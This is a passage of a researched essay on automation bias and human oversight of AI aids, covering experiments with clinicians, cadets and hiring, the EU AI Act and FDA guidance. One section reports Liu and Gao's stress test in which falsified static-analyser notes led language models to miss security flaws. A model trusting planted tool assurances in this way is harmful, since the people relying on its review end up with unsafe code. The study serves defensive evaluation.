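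Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half the images had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall. Automation bias, which the researchers defined as abandoning a correct first estimate for a wrong one from the AI, occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

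The 7% figure for pathologists and the radiologists' results measure different things, so comparing them cannot show that pathologists are more careful. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases that the pathologist had judged correctly alone, which excludes errors the pathologist would have made anyway. The radiologists' unaided judgements were not recorded, so their results could not exclude such errors.

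Because the pathologists gave percentages, they could also move part of the way towards the AI. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 30%, sees the AI's 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more under time pressure. They called this anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a number already seen. But they noted that giving half the weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, so a weight near 0.5 does not by itself show a bias.

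The formula is also useless when the aid reports nothing. If the AI does not flag a second tumour, the expert has no estimate to move towards, and the method cannot detect that the expert searched less.

Like earlier aids, an AI can cause some errors and still reduce the total. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) summarises another experiment from 2023, in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for a torn ligament. With AI, their error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias.

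### Whether training in AI helps

One proposed remedy is AI literacy, which roughly means knowing how to use AI tools well. Doctors who understand how language models fail might be harder to mislead.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial to measure automation bias in doctors using ChatGPT-4o. The trial ran between June and August 2025 with AI-trained doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to its abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial compared doctors exposed to erroneous recommendations with doctors who received only correct ones. The abstract also presents voluntary use as the open question, so the doctors were not required to consult the model.

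This is a more realistic test than forcing advice on people, but it still concerns errors in the model's recommendations. As with the mammograms, comparing wrong advice with right advice cannot show how the doctors would have done alone. The trial also cannot show what the training contributed, because every doctor had it. An earlier Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, cannot show this either, because all 60 doctors received training that specifically covered language models.

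Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared people with different amounts of training. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where all cadets learn about AI and military decisions. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Like the cadets, they were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

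Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer; the final decision was theirs. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested. In the five easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

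In those easier rounds, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages appear to understate the risk of following the AI when it was wrong. The public's 9.0% is 143 errors in 1,592 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, right or wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so the chance of following wrong advice when it was given was about twice as high. In a further analysis restricted to wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

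Kahn and colleagues also reported that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%. These figures probably exaggerate how much people distrusted the AI. If about half of the 1,592 rounds contained correct advice, the public would have rejected it around 90% of the time. That is hard to believe unless the count includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with the advice.

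The cadets' training is only one possible reason for their lower error rate. They also changed their answers less often, whoever advised them, and a person who rarely changes an answer will follow less bad advice even if they are no better at recognising it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is about chance. Many members of the public may have been unable to check the advice, even with the guide. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores. However, people's knowledge and experience of AI did not predict their errors in that analysis, which weakens the case that AI lessons protected the cadets.

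The experiment could not measure omission errors, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledged. When no recommendation came, participants went straight to the next round and had no chance to reconsider. A cadet who is good at resisting bad recommendations might still miss an aircraft the AI failed to point out.

### Telling people that the AI can be wrong

A warning about AI improves people's accuracy only if it leads them to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. A person who always agrees with it also gets 75 right. A warning that leads them to reject 10 of the 25 wrong answers raises their score to 85, but if they also reject 10 of the right answers, the gain disappears. If the chatbot gets 95 right, a person who rejects all five wrong answers still gains nothing if they also reject five of the 95 right ones.

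The West Point experiment gives some evidence of indiscriminate suspicion. The experimenters varied the adviser's description independently of whether its advice was right, so the description couldn't help participants tell good advice from bad. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The weaker description made them less open to advice in general. It had little effect on people of the same age in the public sample, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds.

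Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people recruited online judged answers to hard questions outside their own expertise. The model, a version of GPT-4, had answered 75% of these questions correctly. Participants judged how likely each answer was to be correct, talked to the model, then judged again. Half first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

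Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. People in this study could check the model only by using the model itself, which may repeat its mistake or generate arguments for it, whereas a gauge is independent of the alarm that failed.

In a second study, people read long answers from the model and could check them by searching online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to research its claims. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including wrong ones. They had a warning, a reason to check and an independent source, yet checking sometimes made their errors worse. One explanation is that they based their searches on the model's answer and gave more weight to whatever supported it.

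As in the earlier experiments, everyone had received the warning, so Recchia and colleagues could not measure what it added.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed research on model cards, which describe an AI system's training data, known biases and intended use. Some researchers found that the cards reduced automation bias, while others found no effect. All these warnings concern the answers an AI gives, so a user could heed them by doubting every answer and still never ask what the AI had left out.

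### The responsibility instruction in hiring

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest modern test of primary responsibility, an experiment on choosing job applicants. According to Spichak, 93 people used a dashboard that showed each applicant's suitability score, a summary of their education, abilities and personality, and their conversation with a chatbot. Participants had to open more detailed screens to verify the dashboard's assessment.

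The researchers varied what participants knew and what the dashboard showed. Telling participants about the system's error rates and built-in biases led them to choose suitable candidates more often. Showing ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score also helped. Emphasising that participants were responsible for the final decision did not help.

Kupfer and colleagues concluded that how thoroughly people verified the AI's assessment affected the quality of their decisions. The responsibility instruction may therefore have failed because people choosing an applicant already know the decision is theirs, so it gave them no new reason to open the detailed screens. Information about errors, by contrast, shows them that checking may change the result.

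The instruction only stressed whose decision it was, unlike the accountability that helped students in 2000. But the hiring experiment divided 93 people among several groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured how well people chose among applicants the system had scored, so it does not show whether responsibility would help them find a strong applicant the system never displayed.

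| Experiment | What people knew about the aid | Their responsibility | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Believed it was a new AI product; first ten suggestions correct | Rate each mammogram | The mammogram |
| West Point | Extensively tested or still being tested | Make the final identification | Guide to wing and tail shapes |
| Recchia and colleagues | Right most of the time, but not always | Judge how likely each answer was | The model itself, or online research |
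| Hiring | Some learned about its error rates and biases | Choose applicants; some had this responsibility stressed | Detailed screens about each applicant |

### Experts who show little bias

Strong effects in experiments do not always appear in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot. Notes from consultations with and without the chatbot also showed no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

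This is good evidence that doctors with real patients don't copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. If doctors and the chatbot usually reach the same conclusion, their notes will look alike whether or not the doctors think for themselves. The difference would appear mainly in cases the chatbot got wrong or described incompletely, and a comparison of all notes could hide it.

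Ziadeh and Knoche examined 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. Researchers disagreed about whether experts show automation bias, even when they had tested similar systems that offered one recommendation for the user to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche blamed much of this disagreement on poor descriptions of the tasks and too little testing with the systems' intended users. They also noted that overloaded users sometimes accept an AI's advice to save effort and sometimes stop using the AI.

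Some doctors rely on AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. If the doctors had accepted whatever it suggested, they should have improved.

According to Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro and others reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, though, the combination beat both. Experts who know the subject better than the AI can recognise its bad answers, which may explain some of the weak effects in experts. This advantage will shrink as the models improve. Recchia and colleagues also analysed earlier data and found that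 people's success in overseeing a language model had probably depended on knowing things the model did not.

These results give reason to doubt that professionals routinely follow AI advice. They are much weaker evidence about omission errors, because recognising a wrong answer is a different task from thinking of one the AI left out.

### Checking an answer for what it leaves out

Students in Skitka's flight task could check whether the aid had missed something by glancing at four gauges and a map, but people reading a long AI answer have no similar way to check it at a glance.

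If a language model condenses a 300-page medical record into 20 statements, each with a page reference, a doctor who spends a minute on each reference can check them all in 20 minutes. To make sure the summary left out nothing important, the doctor must do the work it was supposed to save and read the whole record, which takes five hours at a minute a page.

Under the earlier rule, p × L > c, one of the two checks can be worth making when the other is not. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a serious false statement and a 2% chance of a serious omission, and that missing either would do as much harm as losing 100 hours of the doctor's time. Each check is then worth two hours. At these stakes, a sensible doctor would check the summary's statements, which takes 20 minutes, but would not read the record for omissions, which takes five hours.

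Experimental evidence supports the claim about effort. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. People with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. These suggestions were visible, and searching for something missing usually takes longer than correcting a visible error.

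An AI aid can also omit a dangerous finding because of how a person words the question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as air trapped around a lung. When asked for all important findings, four language models reported the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, GPT-4o and a smaller version of it reported the second finding in only 8% and 9% of cases, and two newer Claude models reported it in 48% and 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the four models reported the second finding in any case.

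The result under the strict instruction is unsurprising, since the models did what they were told. The ordinary request for a nodule assessment matters more, because a busy doctor might easily make it and assume the AI would mention an emergency. Shin built the descriptions from templates and used other language models to judge the answers, so the percentages may not apply to real scans. One advanced model in a wider set of seven reliably reported the dangers anyway.

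Shin tested models, not doctors, but cited two studies in which experts made a similar error without AI. In one, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a small picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. In the other, 11 of 12 eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether the patient had a melanoma.

A doctor who asks an AI only about a nodule may also be looking only for a nodule. The two would then tend to miss the same things, which raises the conditional miss rate. In Shin's text scenarios, a second model that worked separately from the first, with an open question instead of the narrow request, recovered every omitted finding in a set of 24.

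Doctors may also become less able to find what the AI misses. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began using it. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the drop may have other explanations, but even a small loss of skill would make doctors a worse backup than you would expect from tests of unaided doctors.

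Fluent writing could also discourage monitoring by making an incomplete answer look finished. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the idea that confident language increases automation bias as plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Language models that rely on another tool

Some companies now give a language model the role that people had in the earlier experiments. In software security, for example, a static analyser inspects code without running it and reports possible flaws, then a language model judges whether the code is safe. The model has both the analyser's report and the code, much as Skitka's students had both an aid and gauges.

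Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how eleven versions of language models from four companies handled false reports from a code analyser. They took pairs of real functions (short units of a program), one with a security flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it. They left the code alone but changed the analyser's notes to give either a false assurance that the flawed function contained a safety check or a false alarm that the fixed function lacked one. The models could have refuted either claim by reading the code, and Liu and Gao told them to reason step by step about the checks before giving a verdict.

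The table shows the results for one DeepSeek model.

| Analyser's notes | Flawed functions found | Fixed functions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 67% |
| False assurance | 64% | – |
| False alarm | – | 79% |

False assurances led the model to miss flaws, but false alarms made it more accurate. Its written answers suggest that this was because it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When it disputed a false alarm, it often quoted the check that the analyser had reported as missing. It repeated false assurances as fact more often than it disputed them.

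In a replication with seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven models. One model in the replication showed little effect from either, partly because it judged nearly every function unsafe.

False assurances may be harder to refute than false alarms, because refuting one means establishing that a check is absent. To test this, Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could therefore identify most false assurances when asked about each one, but it usually did not during an ordinary review. Difficulty still mattered somewhat, because the model was less likely to refute all the false claims about a function when those claims were assurances.

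A false assurance is an explicit all-clear, so it differs from an unflagged event. In another test, Liu and Gao came closer to an unflagged event by deleting the analyser's assurances, which left notes that listed the flawed operation but raised no concern about it. The DeepSeek model found no more of the flaws with these notes than with the false assurances. The true notes had pointed to the missing check, so some of the fall from 75% to 64% may come from losing that pointer rather than from believing the assurance.

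As with people, instructions did not consistently help models. Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims that the model still had to verify, and detection rose from 64% to 82%. On new functions, the same wording raised detection only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Telling the model to quote the code before relying on a note also gave no reliable benefit.

Moving the check into a separate step worked better. The model first tested each of the analyser's claims against the code, then gave a verdict in response to a second request that listed the claims that had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. An Alibaba model's detection rose from 78% to 84%, a gain too small to rule out chance. The method needs a claim to test, so it offers no protection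 when the analyser omits the dangerous operation from its notes.

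## Laws that rely on a responsible overseer, and alternatives to relying on warnings, 2018–2026

Regulators now rely on people to catch AI systems' mistakes, much as American aviation planners in the 1980s expected controllers to catch the conflicts that software missed. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate some medical software as a medical device, partly because health professionals can check the software's recommendations.

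### What the EU requires

The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. Article 14, on human oversight, mainly binds providers. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026.

The first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

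The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most of these abilities help more when a system gives a wrong answer than when it misses something.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Value when the system misses an event |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Can show the overseer where to look, if the provider knows what the system tends to miss |
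| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output (automation bias) | A general reminder, with no cue to look |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Can show how little the lack of an alert proves |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or override its output | Helps mainly once the overseer has found the event |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely | Helps mainly once the overseer has found the event |

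Clause (b) requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but it does not require anyone to test whether they are aware of it or whether awareness changes what they do. The clause also refers to over-reliance on "the output produced by" a system. It does not mention the absence of an alert, though a lawyer could argue that this is an output too.

The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These separate checks are likely to be more independent than those of Skitka's student pairs, who shared one task. But they happen only after the system has identified someone, so they cannot help find a person it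 failed to recognise.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee or how much other work that person may have. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an article warning that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. Such a chart does not show whether the person assigned the duty has time to carry it out.

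These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. It is therefore too early to know how well Article 14 works in practice.

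### What the FDA expects of doctors

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease, falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The guidance is not legally binding. The agency issued this version on 29 January, replacing one from 6 January.

Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

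Mammogram software fails the first criterion, so it remains a device. Prescribing alerts can qualify as non-device software if they also meet the fourth criterion. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and allergies among its examples.

Under that criterion, the FDA includes omission errors in automation bias, describing them as "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". It reasons that the bias grows in urgent situations because people lack time to consider other information, so software for time-critical decisions does not qualify. For other software, it recommends a plain description of the purpose, inputs, methods, data and test results. The software should also tell the user when a patient's data are missing or corrupted. In some cases, developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations.

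Most of this information helps a doctor evaluate a recommendation, but when an alert is missing, there is no recommendation to evaluate. The Australian medical students had time and a drug reference, yet they missed most of the unsafe medicines that their system failed to flag. The experiment does not directly test the FDA's approach, because nobody had told the students which kinds of error the system could detect. A list of those errors might have helped them more than the general instruction to double-check.

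The FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives only one answer. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA warned in an earlier version of the guidance that automation bias may be more likely with a single output than with a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the 6 January revision without seeking public comment. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

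So the doctor's review is part of the justification for regulating the software less. If doctors seldom do it, patients may lose two protections, because the FDA has not examined the software as a device and nobody is checking it in use.

### Whether awareness is enough

These rules can be useful even if warnings alone are not. An overseer needs authority, knowledge and primary indicators, and some employers would not provide them unless the law required it. On the Royal Majesty, nobody had told the officers what the alarm could not detect, and the autopilot ignored the receiver's invalid-data signal. Rules address such failures when they require providers to explain a system's limits and design it for effective oversight.

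Overseers can also correct errors that others report. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may complain and alert the overseer to an error the software did not flag. An overseer with the authority to reverse the decision is then valuable, even if they would never have noticed the error unaided.

The main objection is to clause (b), because awareness of automation bias is among the remedies with the least experimental support against omission errors. Skitka's lesson for students was close to what the clause describes, but neither it nor similar training for professional crews detectably reduced these errors.

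A defender of the clause can reply that the student experiment could easily have missed a one-third reduction in omission errors. A short explanation also takes little effort, so even a small benefit might justify it. Awareness is only one item on the list. The first paragraph requires effective oversight, and a provider could not honestly claim to have achieved that with a warning that overseers ignored. The third paragraph allows stronger measures, such as making overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's output.

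But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how many errors an overseer must catch for oversight to count as effective, or requires anyone to measure how many are caught. A provider can document a warning much more easily than a low miss rate. How regulators and courts interpret "effectively" will determine whether the law produces more than warnings.

### A measure of the overseer's contribution

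Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguished role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on what happens. Primary responsibility is a role responsibility, so an employer can assign it in full to someone whose actions have almost no effect on the outcome.

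They proposed measuring causal responsibility by how unpredictable a person's actions remain once the system's output is known. For a system that sorts cases into two categories and a person who makes the final decision, the measure is:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, a measure of its uncertainty. It equals the negative sum, over all possible actions, of each action's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains when the output is known. The score is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if the two are statistically independent.

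Suppose software screens 1,000 benefit claims for fraud and flags 100. An officer can open any file and decides which claims to investigate. Three officers each investigate 100 claims but choose them differently.

| Officer | Flagged claims investigated (of 100) | Unflagged claims investigated (of 900) | Resp(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always follows the software | 99 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Often departs from it | 80 | 20 | 0.45 |
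| Picks claims at random | 10 | 90 | 1.00 |

Each officer investigates a tenth of all claims, so H(X) is 0.469 in every row. For the first officer, the remaining uncertainty is 0.081 for flagged claims and 0.0125 for unflagged ones. Weighting these by how common the two groups are gives:

H(X|Y) = 0.1 × 0.081 + 0.9 × 0.0125 ≈ 0.019

Resp(X) = 0.019 ÷ 0.469 ≈ 0.04

The first officer is formally in charge of 1,000 decisions, but the software's output almost entirely determines them.

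The third officer has a perfect score but is useless, because the score measures independence, not the quality of decisions. It also cannot replace the conditional miss rate, because the first officer would score 0.04 whether that rate was 0% or 90%. If the software missed only one fraud and the officer's single unflagged investigation uncovered it, the rate was 0%. If the software missed ten and the officer found one, the rate was 90%.

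An overseer can also get a low score without being neglectful. Douer and Meyer calculated scores for an ideal overseer, who knows how good the system is and makes the best use of it. Their main example was an automated weapon that needs a person's approval, and they used "sensitivity" to measure how well the person and the system could each tell real targets from harmless objects. The ideal overseer scored below 0.2 when the system's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, and close to zero when it was more than three times as high. When the system is much more sensitive than the overseer, the overseer should usually follow it, and so has little influence however conscientious they are.

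The score rose when the person and the system's designers weighed the possible errors very differently. With a system three times as sensitive as the person, such a difference raised it from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, because the system's recommendations no longer suited the person's aims. An overseer can therefore contribute more by caring about errors that the designers treated as minor, even without being better at finding them.

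Douer and Meyer also found that requiring a person to approve each action could give the same score as letting the system act unless that person vetoed it. But their model ignores time, and a person with only seconds to veto an action may not manage it. They concluded that broad policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading, because people can be in the loop while having little effect on the outcome.

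The model assumes that the person is rational and that neither the person nor the system changes over time. Both assumptions are doubtful for someone who has watched a reliable aid for months. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model's predictions in two laboratory experiments where people classified items with help from systems of varying ability. The predicted scores correlated strongly with participants' actual influence and with how responsible they felt.

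The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was ideal, which is the opposite of automation bias. Regulators should therefore not simply aim for higher responsibility scores, because an overseer can raise the score by overruling a system that was right.

### Who takes the blame

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, argued that the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

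Obvious examples of people held responsible with only nominal control would be Bainbridge's plant operator, who had a duty to check decisions he could not evaluate, and an overseer whose employer expects them to check more cases than anyone could read. The Tempe test driver is a less clear example. She was convicted and Uber was never charged, but her control was more than nominal because she could have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road.

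In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) suggested a distinction that could help assign blame fairly. They associated negligence with following a system's cues, or relying on the absence of cues, without consulting readily accessible evidence to the contrary. They excluded errors caused by an unreasonable workload from their definition of automation bias. On this view, an employer who gave the overseer no time to check the system, or no primary indicators to check it against, could not simply blame the overseer for failing to look.

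It will often be hard to decide what was "readily accessible." The medical students could open the drug reference at any time, but finding an unflagged error could mean looking up several medicines. And as Moray and Inagaki argued, someone with other work may reasonably skip a check that would have caught the error.

Observers do not always put all the blame on the human. In MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), participants judged apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. They held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, and a human adviser's contribution reduced responsibility by about the same amount. In *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) gave 48 people imaginary cases of flawed work by an analyst and an AI. Participants who believed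 more strongly in perfect automation blamed the analyst less and the AI more.

These results count against the idea that people automatically blame whoever is nearest the machine. They are weaker evidence about courts and employers, who may look first for the person with the formal duty. The participants also judged imaginary decisions, and neither study covered events that a monitoring aid had failed to flag.

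Shifting blame away from overseers also has a disadvantage, because an overseer who expects part of the blame to fall on the software may have less reason to check its output. In the 2000 experiment, students who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer omission errors. The AI Act does not settle how to divide responsibility after an error. Gitau (2026) pointed out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that a harmed patient might hold the clinician, the developer or the hospital responsible.

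### Judging before seeing the output

Many proposed alternatives to warnings change how an overseer responds to advice. Gitau recommended showing the model's confidence, requiring doctors to document that they had confirmed its recommendations, and making it easy to disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues proposed tools that make users stop and reflect. These are untested suggestions, and most apply only when the aid makes a recommendation.

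A better way to protect against an aid's failure to flag a problem is to hide its output until the person has searched the case and recorded a judgement. If the aid can then add findings but never remove them, a missing alert cannot lead the person to dismiss something they have already noticed. In the prescribing experiment, students missed 49.1% of unsafe medicines without an alert system and 77.8% when the system failed to flag them. If students searched before seeing any alerts, as carefully as those without a system, the 77.8% should fall to about 49.1%.

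That is probably a best case. Someone who knows that the aid's marks will follow may search less carefully at first. In the British mammography follow-up, readers with the aid were told to examine the films before looking at the marks, yet they still missed more of the cancers the aid had not marked than readers without it did. The two groups differed in other ways, but the instruction did not guarantee a good search.

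The pathologists and the West Point participants also gave their own answers before receiving the AI's, so that the researchers could measure how far the advice changed them. Neither experiment included a comparison group that saw the advice first or measured omission errors.

This approach requires a complete unaided search of every case, which uses up most of the time the aid could have saved. That may be acceptable for a mammogram or a prescription, but it would defeat the purpose of using AI to summarise a 300-page medical record, and it is impossible for a pilot whose gauges change continuously.

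### Reviewing a sample of unflagged cases

An employer can instead accept that overseers will search some cases less thoroughly, and have a second person review a random sample of the cases the aid did not flag. For this review to be independent, the second person must not see the aid's output or the first person's decision. Otherwise, they may miss the same things the aid and the first person missed.

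When errors are rare, a random sample finds very few of them. In the earlier screening example, the aid left 8,920 women's images unmarked, and ten of those women had cancer. If the first reader missed six of the ten, a second reader who never made a mistake would have to examine the images of about 1,500 women for each missed cancer found. A hospital that reviewed a random 5% of the women's images would expect to find about one missed cancer for every three groups of this size. Sampling takes far fewer reviews to find each error where errors are common. If 3% of unflagged prescriptions contained an error that the doctor had missed, a pharmacist would find one in about every 33 reviewed.

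Checking a sample may do more to change the first overseer's behaviour than to correct the cases in it. An overseer who knows that someone will re-examine a few silent cases each week has to be able to answer for them. Uber's cameras could have served this purpose, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The accountability experiment gives some reason to expect fewer omission errors, although its participants expected to answer for their whole performance. Neither that experiment nor the others with monitoring aids described so far tested random review.

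### Planted test cases

In airport baggage screening, software can insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards display a notice that it was a test. An employer could test people who use a monitoring aid in the same way, by occasionally planting an event that the aid is set not to flag.

Planted events make a check more likely to find something. In the earlier example, the operator's aid fails to announce one event every ten hours, and looking at the gauge costs 20 cents in a quiet minute and $2 in a busy one. Suppose a missed event costs passengers $3,000, but the operator has only $300 at stake. A look is then worth 50 cents to the operator, so the operator checks only in quiet minutes and misses half of the unannounced events. Together, looking and missed events cost $156 an hour.

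Suppose the employer plants nine events every ten hours, and the operator minds missing a planted event as much as a real one. Each check is then worth $5 to the operator, who now checks every minute. The hourly cost falls to $66, not counting the time spent on the tests. But if a missed event really costs only $300, the operator's original policy cost $21 an hour, and the tests have made things worse. Planted events are therefore most useful where other people bear most of the loss.

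Planted cases also show people that the aid can fail. In the Berlin experiments, seeing a failure increased checking more than a warning alone did, but those failures were wrong diagnoses rather than missed events. Laboratory researchers have measured omission errors since 1989 by staging events that the aid does not flag, but the studies of monitoring aids described here did not compare people who expected such tests with people who did not.

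Realistic tests of an overseer need past cases that the aid failed to flag. It is easier for an employer to suppress the alert for events the aid detects, but such tests would make overseers look better than they are, because the mammogram readers found those cancers easier to spot than the ones the program had really missed. The employer must also withdraw every test before it causes harm, so that no patient is treated for a planted disease, for example. If tests greatly outnumber real events, an overseer may assume that a real emergency is another test.

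### Less competing work

Of the alternatives considered here, reducing workload has the most direct laboratory evidence on omission errors. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants with no other tasks caught nearly all the malfunctions that the automated aid didn't flag.

This remedy works best when checking is quick. The medical students had no second task to remove, so for work like theirs an employer would probably gain more by making each check shorter.

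The main cost arises when an overseer monitors an aid while doing a full-time job, because removing their other tasks means hiring someone else to do them. A cheaper compromise would be to remove competing tasks only when the aid is most likely to fail, for instance when a hospital starts using it on a new group of patients. Like a confidence display, this would help people check when it is most worthwhile, but it depends on someone knowing when the risk is high. The "necessary support" in Article 26 could include enough time for oversight, although this is not explicit in the article.

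### Measuring the miss rate in service

Whichever remedy an employer chooses, it needs to know how often overseers miss what the aid misses. Ordinary records tend to understate this rate. Suppose an aid fails to flag 100 events, the overseer catches 40, and complaints later reveal 10 of the other 60. The records then contain 50 unflagged events, of which the overseer missed 10, so the overseer's miss rate appears to be 20% when it is 60%.

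The logs that deployers must keep under Article 26 would not solve this problem by themselves. They may show which of the system's outputs an overseer changed, but they might not record an event that both the system and the overseer missed. Cameras that monitor drivers' eyes have a similar limitation, since a record of where a driver looked does not show what the driver missed.

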